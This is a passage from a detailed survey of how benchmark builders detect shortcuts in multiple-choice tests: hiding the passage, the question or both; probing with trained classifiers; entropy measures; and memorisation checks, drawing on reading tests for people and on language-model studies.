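Two of the results need more caution, starting with the 83% on TruthfulQA. Many of its answers are complete statements, so a model that has learned some biology can reject the claim that watermelons grow in stomachs without seeing the question. The classifier may have scored well partly by recognising true statements, which is close to the ability the benchmark is meant to test. The six surface features don't capture such knowledge, so their lower score is better evidence of a flaw in the wording.

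The MMMU-Pro result may have a different problem. The benchmark contains each question in two formats, one with the question as text and one with everything in an image, and Chandak and colleagues used both. Unless they kept both versions of each question on the same side of the random split, the classifier trained on the answers to about half of its test questions, and memorizing those answers could account for most of the 51%.

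A low score can mislead too. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model, it did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and MMLU. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, it did no better than always choosing the same option, because it had failed to learn even its training items. Before treating a near-chance result as evidence that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, a builder should check that the probe fit its training data.

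### Separating prior knowledge from patterns in the test set

Brown and colleagues accounted for prior knowledge by testing the same model before and after training. They gave Qwen2-7B, a language model that cannot process images, the questions and options of several visual benchmarks and recorded how much probability it assigned to the correct options before training. Then they trained it by five-fold cross-validation on the test set itself and measured the probability again on the items it had not trained on. For VSI-Bench questions that ask for a number, they used a score that gives partial credit for close answers.

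The untrained model's correct answers must come from prior knowledge, general habits or luck. The increase in score after training is an estimate of how much a model can learn from patterns in the test set. The researchers calculated the differences below from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and objects in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
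| CV-Bench (objects in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (selected to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The largest increases came from the two benchmarks whose questions follow templates. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the answers to counting questions are "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, the answer is books in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase in none of the 42 that mention one. A model can learn these patterns from only a few examples.

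The best argument for training the probe comes from comparing MMStar with the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. The untrained model scored about 25% on both, which is what guessing would give on MMStar, so a benchmark builder who only prompted the model would have rated the two alike. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on VSI-Bench.

On MMMU, by contrast, training on the text added almost nothing, but GPT-4o, a much stronger model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that success without images on MMMU mostly reflects knowledge from earlier training. That is plausible for college-level questions, but the evidence comes from two different models, and Qwen2-7B may have been too weak to pick up patterns that GPT-4o could use. The measured gain from training also depends on the scoring rule. If each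 answer counts as right or wrong, training raised Qwen2-7B's score on MMMU by 5.4 points, even though the model did not give the correct options more probability on average.

Training can also teach a model the answer format, which subtraction counts as knowledge of the test set. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave such answers the score expected from guessing. If they had counted them as wrong, the gain would have been 18.4 points instead of 13.1, and the extra five points would have reflected only the untrained model's failure to follow the format. A builder could get a fairer starting point by first training the model on a different benchmark with the same format.

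### The objection that models never see the test answers

One objection to this method is that the probe trains on the correct answers to most of the test set, while a model under evaluation should never have seen any of them. The probe's score of 42.7 on VSI-Bench without the videos would then be no evidence of how today's models get their scores.

The objection did not arise for the hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018, because the systems tested on SNLI had also been trained on its training set and could have learned the same cues. Most language models are now tested on a benchmark without being trained on it, so a classifier's success no longer shows that they could have learned the cues it used.

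Brown and colleagues reply that the method is an audit for benchmark designers to run before release. Its score measures the dataset, not any model's performance. They also argue that a model can learn the same patterns without training on the test set, if its training data came from a similar process. To test this, they generated 10,000 questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using different scenes, and trained a video model on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. A developer who saw only the first number could mistake the gain for a large improvement in spatial reasoning.

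This is a good answer for benchmarks like VSI-Bench, where anyone can produce more questions from the templates. It is less convincing for patterns that exist only in one particular test set. Brown and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method finds these patterns too, since a probe trained on separate data would miss them. But a model that has not seen the test set cannot learn them either, for the same reason. Builders with enough questions could run the probe once by cross-validation on the test set and once after training it on separate questions from the same source. The score after separate training would be the better guide to what models can learn elsewhere, and the cross-validated score would help builders find items to inspect.

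Running the probe takes little compute in either case. Cross-validation on the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench took about 36 minutes on a single GPU, and the random forest takes only seconds on an ordinary processor. The builder can use the probe's score on each question to decide which items to rewrite or remove.

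## Hiding the passage

Word counts and weak classifiers miss items that a solver could answer from general knowledge. A no-passage test can catch these items by giving a more capable solver only the question and the options. Researchers tested people this way long before they tested machines.

### Reading tests for people

In the 1970s Jim Pichert, at the University of Illinois, gave 17 secretaries and other staff a fifth-grade reading test without the passages. They averaged 33 correct answers out of 45 and did significantly better than chance on 36 of the questions, according to *On the Theory and Measurement of Reading Comprehension* (Royer and Cunningham, 1978). Adults know much more than ten-year-olds, so this is weak evidence that children could do the same. But Pyrczak in 1972 and Tuinman in 1973–74 had already found smaller effects of the same kind in readers of the intended age.

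In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz and colleagues had college students answer reading questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, without seeing the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those who did well tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and questions that were hard with the passages tended to be hard without them. Katz and colleagues concluded that the test measured, to a substantial degree, things unrelated to reading comprehension. A follow-up on the revised test, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, classed more than 60% of the items as flawed.

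The word "unrelated" may be too strong. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked students how they had answered the questions without the passages. Most often, the students had chosen answers consistent with the other questions in the set, or had used all the questions and answers to work out what the missing passage was about. These strategies were also the most successful. Good readers were unsurprisingly better at this, since reconstructing a text from fragments takes some reading skill.

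Machine tests usually present each question alone, so a solver can't use one question to answer another. Suppose the passage about James Lind came with a second question, asking why the navy took so long to issue lemon juice after his experiment. A solver given both questions could answer the first from the second. If a benchmark presents several questions together, the no-passage test should also present them together.

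Royer and Cunningham argue that no test can remove prior knowledge from reading, because understanding a text means connecting it with what the reader already knows. They think ordinary reading tests are good at predicting how someone will cope with other texts but poor at measuring progress, because a pupil whose score rises may have become a better reader or may just know more. The same problem arises when developers use a reading benchmark to show that a new model reads better than the previous one.

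Some kinds of question are easier than others to guess without the passage. Liang (2019), in *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension Component*, gave 343 students at two schools in Guangzhou an English exam with and without its passages. Questions about the main idea or the meaning of a word depended least on the passage. Questions about stories depended on it more than questions about expository texts, perhaps because readers can't know what happens in an unfamiliar story without reading it. This adds to the concern about Belebele's factual passages.

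The results have sometimes led publishers to change a test. Keenan and Betjemann reported in 2006 that people who hadn't seen the passages scored above chance on most of the multiple-choice questions in the Gray Oral Reading Test, which clinicians use to assess reading problems. A later edition has open-ended questions, and PAR says on its *GORT-5* page that this format makes the items depend on the passage. Open-ended questions do stop readers from eliminating implausible options, but a child who knows the subject could still answer correctly without the passage.

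Running every test twice on large groups of pupils is expensive. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* proposes using language models instead and tries this on 79 items from PIRLS, an international reading test for schoolchildren. A language model knows far more than a child, so this creates the same mismatch between reader and test as with Pichert's secretaries. Benchmarks for language models don't have this problem, because the model is the intended reader.

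### Setting up the test for a machine

Researchers can train a solver on items without passages, or take one that already answers reading questions and leave the passage out of its input. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) did both in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*. They expected the solver trained without passages to do better and treated its score as an upper limit on what a solver can achieve with general knowledge. This limit applies only to the type of solver they used, a fairly small language model called ELECTRA, because a larger model may know more.

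If the prompt still tells a language model to answer from the passage, the model may reply that there isn't one. The prompt should instead ask the model for the most likely answer, even if its confidence is low.

Some models will refuse to answer when the passage is hidden, and how those refusals are scored can determine whether a model appears to beat chance. Suppose a model declines to answer 40% of a set of four-option items and gets 40% of the others right. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 24%, about what random guessing would get. If each refusal earns a quarter of a point, the expected score for a guess, it scores 34%. Builders should report the number of refusals so that readers can calculate both scores.

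*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) has 1,604 questions, in several answer formats, about long case files that a program generated for invented crimes, medical incidents and financial frauds. Three language models tried every question without the case file, with instructions to abstain unless they were confident. An abstention did not count as correct. Moharir and colleagues removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models got right.

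Requiring two correct answers reduces the number of good questions lost to lucky guesses, but some will still be lost. RECON's single-answer multiple-choice questions have six options. If three models guess independently, at least two of them will be right with probability

3 × (1/6)² × (5/6) + (1/6)³ = 7.4%.

That would be about 29 of the 392 questions in this format. With four options, the same rule could remove 15.6% of a benchmark even if none of its questions could be answered without the passage. Abstaining lowers these numbers, but RECON's three models abstained on only 15% to 20% of the questions that survived the filter, so some of the 190 were probably removed by lucky guesses.

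In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a model each of their newly generated questions three times without any supporting text, and rejected the question if any reply contained the correct answer. This works for questions with written answers, which are hard to guess. With four-option items, the same rule would reject 58% of them even if the model guessed at random. For these items, it makes more sense to shuffle the options before each run and average the results.

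Trained solvers also vary from one training run to the next. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022), an earlier paper by the Raina team, describes a nearly identical no-passage solver. Both solvers were trained on RACE++, a collection of English exam questions for Chinese students, and tested on other RACE++ questions and on ReClor, a set of logic questions for graduates. The earlier solver scored 57.3% on RACE++ and 34.8% on ReClor, and the later one scored 59.1% and 38.0%. A difference of two or three points between no-passage scores may therefore mean very little.

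Finally, the same model should answer the same items with the passages, so that the two scores can be compared. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with the evidence, but one scores 0.10 without it and the other 0.50. The evidence adds 0.50 to the first system's score and only 0.10 to the second's, which the score of 0.60 does not show. The comparison would be meaningless if the two scores came from different models or were scored by different rules.

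### Results on reading benchmarks

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran the test on five well-known datasets. They replaced each passage with a random one. Where a system had to pick its answer out of the passage, they instead used meaningless text with the possible answers scattered through it.

| Dataset | System | With passage | Without passage |
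|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (20 sets of questions made from templates) | Memory network | 30% to 100% | 10% to 91% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | Memory network | 35.0% | 29.1% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | Gated attention reader | 74.9% | 50.6% |
| Children's Book Test, missing prepositions | Memory network | 55.2% | 56.9% |
| CNN (news stories) | Gated attention reader | 77.8% | 25.6% |
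| Who-did-What (news stories) | Gated attention reader | 67.0% | 41.8% |
| SQuAD (F1 score) | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 |

The Children's Book Test deletes a word from a sentence and offers ten candidates. The passage is the preceding 20 sentences. The memory network did slightly better on prepositions without the passage, probably because the grammar of a sentence often determines which preposition fits.

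The two rows for missing names show why the solver must be able to use the passage. The memory network gained only six points from the passage, while the gated attention reader, a better system, gained 24 on the same questions. The gated attention reader also scored much higher without the passage, so the memory network's results underestimated both the value of the passage and the size of the shortcut.

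In both CNN and Who-did-What, a system must fill in a name missing from a sentence about a news story. CNN's builders replaced all the names with arbitrary labels, so a system could not use what it had learned about particular people. Kaushik and Lipton suspect this explains CNN's better result.

They also call SQuAD unusually carefully designed, but its score of 4.0 can't be compared with the others. SQuAD offers no options, so without the passage QANet had to find the answer among random words and the answers to other questions. QANet also had much less general knowledge than a current language model. The SQuAD passages come from Wikipedia, and a model trained on Wikipedia that can write its own answers would probably do far better.

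Two years later, in *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to answer the questions in RACE without the passages. RACE, the original version of RACE++, has nearly 100,000 questions. RoBERTa got 47.1% right, and Berzak and colleagues concluded that machines could guess 47% of the questions. If we correct for lucky guesses, the share that RoBERTa could solve without the passages is about 29%, which is still a lot for a reading exam.

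They had also built a smaller dataset, OneStopQA, with 486 questions about paragraphs from the *Guardian*. Its four options always have the same roles:

- A is the key, and usually does not copy the passage word for word.
- B is a plausible misreading of the part of the passage that contains the answer.
- C refers to another part of the passage that does not answer the question.
- D has no support in the passage but would seem plausible to someone who had not read it.

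One question asks about the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs. The correct answer is "Regulating international policy on drugs". Options B and C both concern Bolivia, which the article discusses, and D is about negotiating extradition agreements for drug traffickers. Even with these rules, someone who had never seen the article could probably dismiss the options about Bolivia as too specific and choose the correct answer.

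Before finishing the dataset, Berzak and colleagues also had 32 participants per question guess the answer, read the paragraph and then answer again. The writers reviewed any question for which more than 60% of participants had chosen the correct answer before reading. This threshold is lenient for four-option questions, since a question that half of readers can guess would pass without review.

RoBERTa scored 37.2% on OneStopQA without the passages, which corresponds to a solvable share of about 16%. The gap between RACE and OneStopQA may overstate the effect of OneStopQA's design, because RoBERTa had trained on about 88,000 RACE questions but fewer than 300 from OneStopQA. It therefore had much less opportunity to learn the habits of OneStopQA's writers.

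Hiding only the sentences needed for the answer gave a similar result. RoBERTa scored 41.1%, about four points more than without any of the paragraph, so the rest of the text gave little away. When it saw only those sentences, it scored 87.3%, compared with 86.0% for the whole paragraph. Xia has a formula for such comparisons:

share recovered = (*S*_full − *S*_none)/(*S*_evidence − *S*_none),

where the three scores are for the full text, no text, and the relevant evidence alone. For OneStopQA this is (86.0 − 37.2)/(87.3 − 37.2), or 97%. RoBERTa therefore lost almost nothing by having to find the relevant sentences for itself.

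Without the passages, people did worse than RoBERTa. Online participants who received a bonus for each correct guess scored about 39% on RACE and 32% on OneStopQA. Berzak and colleagues found that the questions both people and RoBERTa guessed correctly made up 18% of RACE and 12% of OneStopQA. If the two had been unrelated, multiplying their accuracies would predict 18.5% and 11.9%. It seems that knowing which questions people could guess would barely help predict which ones RoBERTa could. Berzak and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa used statistical patterns in the wording that people find hard to spot. If so, testing questions on people without the passages can't replace testing them on a model.

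Liusie and colleagues found even higher scores. They trained ELECTRA on three datasets of four-option questions, with and without the passages. The last column shows the no-passage solver's scores on the other two datasets after training only on RACE++.

| Dataset | With passage | Without passage | Without passage, trained on RACE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 85.0% | 57.3% | – |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 84.5% | 68.5% | 54.0% |
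| ReClor (logic) | 69.8% | 51.8% | 34.8% |

They also cite QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long articles, as an earlier case in which systems did reasonably well without the text. Word overlap was almost useless for answering QuALITY's questions, so passing the word-overlap test did not show that a benchmark would pass the hidden-passage test.

### Measuring how much one item gives away

Accuracy over a whole dataset does not identify the items to rewrite, and a correct answer to a single item may be luck. Liusie and colleagues therefore use the probabilities that the solver assigns to the options. If these are *p*₁ to *p*₄, the solver's uncertainty is the entropy

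*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃ + *p*₄ log₂ *p*₄),

measured in bits. The effective number of options is *N* = 2^*H*. A solver with no idea gives each option 0.25, so *H* is 2 bits and *N* is 4. A solver that is certain has an entropy of zero, and *N* is 1.

The second measure is the information the passage adds, which is the entropy without the passage minus the entropy with it. Suppose a solver gives the correct answer to the Lind item a probability of 0.7 without the passage and 0.97 with it, and splits the rest equally among the three distractors.

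| | Without passage | With passage |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Contribution of the key to *H* | 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.360 | 0.97 × 0.044 = 0.043 |
| Contribution of the distractors | 3 × 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.997 | 3 × 0.01 × 6.644 = 0.199 |
| Entropy *H* | 1.357 bits | 0.242 bits |
| Effective number of options *N* | 2.56 | 1.18 |

Without the passage, the solver is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely options. The passage reduces this uncertainty from 1.357 bits to 0.242 bits, a difference of 1.115 bits. If all the options had been equally likely without the passage, the reduction would have been 1.758 bits.

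These measures are accurate only if the probabilities are. Liusie and colleagues found that their solvers were overconfident by about five percentage points, and corrected this by dividing the scores used to compute the probabilities by a constant, called the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing which option comes first. In the Lind example, a temperature of 1.5 would lower the top probability from 0.7 to 0.55 and raise the effective number of options from 2.56 to 3.26. A builder who flags every item with an effective number below 3 would flag this item before the correction but not after.

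On RACE++, the no-passage solver was nearly certain about many questions, and usually right. On others, the effective number of options was between 2 and 3, which suggests that the solver could eliminate one or two distractors. Three graduate students, also working without passages, correctly answered 92% of the 100 questions on which the solver was most certain and 32% of the 100 on which it was least certain. Seeing the passage raised the students' accuracy by about 70 percentage points on the 50 questions for which it added the most information, and by about 23 points on the 50 for which it added the least.

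This seems to conflict with Berzak and colleagues' finding that people and RoBERTa guessed different questions. The way the questions were selected may explain the difference. The 100 questions the solver found easiest were less than 2% of the test set, and people may well agree with a machine on such extreme cases but not on the rest. Entropy is therefore a good way to find the worst items, but the graduate students' 92% is weak evidence of how many RACE++ questions an exam candidate could guess.

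Neither measure uses the correct answer (the key), so a good item can look bad. Suppose someone rewrites the Lind passage as fiction, so that the men who drank vinegar recovered, and makes vinegar the key. Without the passage, a solver might give the fruit a probability of 0.97 and the other options 0.01 each. With it, the solver might give vinegar 0.6, the fruit 0.38, and the others 0.01 each. Its entropy rises from 0.242 to 1.106 bits, so the passage appears to have removed 0.86 bits of information, even though nobody could answer the item without reading the passage. Liusie and colleagues found a few such negative values and attribute the solver's poor accuracy on those questions to passages that contradict general knowledge. Builders can catch these cases by also recording the probability of the key, which here rises from 0.01 to 0.6.

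### Three ways to succeed without the passage

A solver may already know the answer. One RACE++ question asks what people mainly use Google for, and another asks which word is closest in meaning to "scorched". Neither really needs a passage, and the second is one of the vocabulary questions that Liang also found easy to answer without one.

Other questions have distractors that the question rules out. One asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers a man's name among the options. Another asks what children with little self-control are more likely to do. Three of its options are desirable, such as becoming wealthy, and the fourth is adopting negative behaviours.

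Finally, the model may have memorised the answer after seeing the item or its passage during training. This is the most damaging cause, because the model may repeat that answer even when the passage is shown, in which case its score with the passage is not evidence of reading either.

Liusie and colleagues call what their solver relied on "world knowledge". Their best evidence is that it scored 54.0% on CosmosQA after training only on RACE++. The habits of RACE++'s question writers should not have helped much on a different dataset, and after the same training the solver scored below chance when it saw only the options. But these results do not show how much of its success came from knowing answers and how much from eliminating poor distractors.

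Builders can separate the causes by changing the items and repeating the test:

- Replace the distractors with more plausible ones. If accuracy falls to chance, the old distractors were the problem.
- Reword the question and options without changing the facts. A solver that knows the subject will still succeed, but one that has memorised the wording may not.
- Replace the real people, places and things with invented ones throughout the item. This removes both knowledge of the facts and memory of the text, so it cannot distinguish between them.

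Liu and colleagues used the third method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. GPT-5 answered 50.0% of the original questions without the documents and 1.4% of the versions with invented names. Most HotpotQA questions require a written answer, so poor distractors cannot explain the original score.

Using a new passage rules out memorisation, but models can still answer correctly without it for other reasons. No model can have seen RECON's generated case files before their release, yet at least two of the three models still answered each of 190 questions correctly without them. Those answers must have come from general expectations about such cases, clues in the questions and options, or luck.

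A dataset can also prevent solvers from succeeding without the passage by using the same question with passages that have opposite answers. IBM-Debater has 200 speeches on 50 controversial topics, which a solver must classify as for or against. Each topic has equal numbers of speeches on both sides, so knowing the topic does not help. Raina and colleagues' no-passage solver scored exactly 50%, while their ordinary solver scored 65% with the transcripts. Any solver that always gives the same answer for a topic will be right half the time, so the 50% is evidence of a good design but not of a weak solver.

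### Why the result depends on the model and its date

A no-passage result depends on the model as well as the dataset. Liu and colleagues tested three models on three older datasets used to evaluate retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. The table shows the models' accuracy without any documents.

| Dataset | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
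|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0% | 45.9% | 31.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 62.9% | 38.6% | 40.0% |
| QASC (multiple-choice science questions) | 75.0% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

The paper summarises these results as a range of 31% to 78%, although its own table goes up to 82%. Each dataset's sample had only 70 to 100 questions, so differences of a few points are unreliable. But the 24-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA is too large to ignore. A builder who had tested only the Claude model would have missed many questions that GPT-5 could answer without the passage. The ranking of models also changes between datasets, so a builder can't rely on testing only the model that did best on another benchmark.

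High scores without the documents make it hard to compare systems that search for them. With GPT-5 writing the answers, four retrieval methods scored between 83.8% and 86.5% on the original HotpotQA questions, and between 29.7% and 47.3% on the versions with invented names. The new questions were evidently harder for reasons besides the loss of prior knowledge, because GPT-5's accuracy with the correct documents also fell, from 83.8% to 43.2%. Those reasons may explain some of the wider spread.

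Liu and colleagues argue that this problem gets worse over time, as public datasets enter training data and later models can answer more of the questions from memory. They call this benchmark ageing. The idea is plausible, but their experiment compares different models at one time and does not follow a dataset over several years. Results from the RACE exams come closer to testing it. Without the passages, RoBERTa scored 47.1% on RACE in 2020, and Liusie and colleagues' ELECTRA scored 57.3% on RACE++ in 2022. Both had trained on such questions, so the increase probably reflects better models more than leaked answers. The comparison is also imperfect, because RACE++ adds college-level questions and the later score came from three models combined.

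The score without the passage can rise even if the benchmark stays out of the training data, because newer models know more about the world. Questions about recent events are safer only until developers train models on news that covers those events. A builder who reports that a dataset passed a no-passage test should therefore give the exact model version and the date, and repeat the test when stronger models appear.

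Moharir and colleagues used three models to filter out 190 questions, then ran the same models on the remaining 1,414 without the case files. GPT-5.1 answered 4.1% correctly. The researchers point out that the filtering itself makes this figure low, because it kept the questions that those models mostly failed. A model not used in the filtering would give a fairer estimate of how many guessable questions remain.

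## Hiding the question as well

A solver without the passage can still use the question, which may rule out some of the options. An options-only test hides both the passage and the question. Fine-tuned classifiers often do well on such tests, but they are trained on hundreds or thousands of the benchmark's own answers. A prompted language model gets only an instruction to pick the correct option and perhaps a few solved examples.

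It is surprising that prompting a model with only the options works at all, because many lists of options have no correct answer without a question. One item in ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, offers oil, coal, trees and aluminium. Trees are the only renewable resource, aluminium is the only metal and oil is the only liquid, so each could be the correct answer to a different question. A model given only this list should do no better than guessing.

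### Letters, single options and guessed questions

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer choices from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. The prompts included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was significantly higher than it would be from always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest margin was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 70B, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag. HellaSwag is a special case because people wrote its correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style.

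Balepur and colleagues then looked for an explanation, starting with memorisation. They showed the models each question but made the options useless. One version printed the correct answer next to all four letters, another left the letters blank, and a third listed no options. A model could find the right letter only by remembering it. Accuracy rose above the baseline in only one case, and only slightly. But a model could also have memorised the answer together with the other options. If it remembered "trees" as the answer that goes with oil, coal and aluminium, it would fail all three tests but succeed when it saw the options.

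They also tested whether the models could choose answers by judging each option on its own. Each model labeled every option separately as true or false. If it labeled *m* options true and the correct answer was among them, it scored 1/*m* of a point. It scored zero if it rejected the correct answer but accepted another option, and a quarter of a point if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw the four options together, which suggests that they compare options. But they may have done worse because labeling a single word such as "trees" true or false is a strange task. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with single options, as one would expect if the style of an ending shows whether it is correct.

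The last explanation was that the models work out the missing question. In this test, a model wrote a question to fit the options, then answered it in a separate prompt. Its accuracy on ARC and MMLU was close to its options-only accuracy. Replacing the guessed question with a random one from the test set lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the guesses were useful. But answering a guessed question and answering from the options alone agreed only moderately on which items were correct, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32, so guessing the question is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

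The researchers also read some of the questions LLaMA-2 guessed on ARC. Of 50 items it had answered correctly by this method, 43 had a guessed question that one of the options could answer, and 42% of those 43 guesses (about 18) had the same meaning as the original question. None of the guesses for 50 items it had answered incorrectly had the same meaning as the original.

In another sample of 100, a person with web access answered the guessed questions. When a question was answerable but different from the original, the person scored 0.293 on average. Balepur and colleagues count this as better than the 0.25 expected from guessing. But the difference is only about one standard error for a sample of this size, so a wrongly guessed question seems to help little more than having no question.

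### Memory of the options

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Question Really Matter?* that memory matters much more. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks, two of them in Chinese. They left out chat models because these may have learned to refuse a prompt without a question. Most of the models beat chance when shown only the options. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag this way, and 89.2% when shown the whole item.

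Shuffling the options barely changed the scores. On the harder part of ARC, the average went from 38.4% to 38.2%, so a preference for certain letters cannot explain the results. Cao and colleagues then kept each key but replaced its distractors with wrong options from other questions. A model that chose the key based on that option alone should still have chosen it, but Qwen2-72B's score fell from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU and from 53.2% to 32.5% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions.

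They suspect that the models remembered the original combinations of options. Guessing the question from the options would also explain the drop. If "trees" appeared next to a planet, a tool and a temperature, nothing in the list would suggest a question about renewable resources.

To test memory more directly, Cao and colleagues trained models on 15 subjects from a benchmark, then compared their options-only scores on those subjects with their scores on 15 others.

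| Benchmark and model | Subjects used in training | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B | 30.8% before, 63.1% after | 27.7% before, 36.5% after |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams), LLaMA-3-8B | 33.3% before, 62.9% after | 32.0% before, 34.4% after |

Models can answer memorised items without seeing the question. But this does not show that existing models had memorised them, because here the researchers supplied the test items. LLaMA-2 also gained nearly nine points on other MMLU subjects, which suggests that it learned something more general about the benchmark.

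A comparison between two existing models is better evidence. On CMMLU, MiniCPM3-4B did much worse than LLaMA-3-70B when the questions were shown, but better when they were hidden. If options-only success came from knowing the subject, the larger model should have scored higher both times. The smaller model may have seen more Chinese exam questions in training, though not necessarily these.

Cao and colleagues then built a detector for memorised items. It shuffles the options four times and flags the item if the model picks the correct option at least twice. The detector had an F1 score of 0.80 in their test, but all the memorised items came from HellaSwag and all the others from MMLU, so the score may partly reflect differences between the two benchmarks.

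Memory probably accounts for some options-only success. None of these experiments shows how much.

### What reasoning models write

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another kind of evidence. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, tested 12 models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without the questions, and with and without written reasoning, under a prompt to use "any strategy necessary".

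Every model beat chance when shown only the options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, or a solvable share of about 41% after correcting for guessing. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the models could see the question. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly.

The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. The table gives options-only accuracy on ARC for six of the models. The last two columns show the results with "I don't know" added as an option and with a standard exam prompt.

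| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning, "I don't know" added | Reasoning, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 46.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 50.8% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 48.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 45.3% | 42.0% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 45.0% | 45.9% |

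Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored seven points lower with the standard prompt. The researchers found that such drops came mainly from models declining to answer. A benchmark builder who uses an ordinary exam prompt may therefore underestimate how well a model can score without the question.

On SuperGPQA, three of the models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) scored about the same with and without the question when they did not reason, so their ordinary scores without reasoning were poor evidence of graduate-level knowledge. With reasoning, seeing the question made a clear difference.

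To find out how the models chose their answers, one researcher read 180 reasoning traces, the texts the models had written about ARC items. Equal numbers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3, and they included both right and wrong answers. The researcher sorted the traces by strategy, and a second researcher labelled 20 of them independently, with 93% agreement.

| Strategy | Example from a trace |
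|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | It is true in general that living things need energy |
| Eliminating false options | Rabbits eat plants, not mice |
| Noticing a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | The question must be about getting reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger consider only the shallow cues a clear problem, because the other strategies require knowledge or reasoning. On ARC, traces with a shallow cue were less likely to end in a correct answer, but on MMLU no strategy predicted whether the answer was correct.

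The researchers then compared the guessed questions with the real ones. When a model answered correctly, its guess matched the original in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered wrongly, the figures were 9% and 13%. These percentages cover only the traces in which a model guessed a question, so they do not show what share of all correct answers came from guessing it. No guess reproduced the original word for word, which is some evidence against memorisation, though the researchers do not rule it out.

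The gap between 83% and 9% may not mean that guessing the question leads to the right answer, because the models could instead be choosing an option first and then making up a question to suit it. A model that picks trees because they are the only living thing on the list will probably suppose that the question was about renewable resources. That guess is likely to match the real question if the key is trees, but cannot match if the key is aluminium. The match rate would therefore be much higher for correct answers even if the models always chose the option first.

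All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier. Models released in 2026 are much stronger and can probably guess more of the missing questions, but nobody seems to have published comparable options-only scores for them.

### Whether success without the question is a fault

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, think the problem is serious. They argue that a person who picks the right answer without reading the question has not understood it, and that the same goes for a model. To measure how much the options alone influence a model, they take its two highest-scoring options, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and compare

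Δ(choice) = *S*(*x*₁ without the question) − *S*(*x*₂ without the question)

with

Δ(question) = [*S*(*x*₁ with the question) − *S*(*x*₂ with the question)] − Δ(choice),

where *S* is the score that the model gives an option, usually the logarithm of its probability. If Δ(choice) is larger, they call the decision choice-sensitive. Suppose a model prefers trees to aluminium by 0.7 before it sees the question and by 1.0 afterwards. The question has added only 0.3, so the decision is choice-sensitive.

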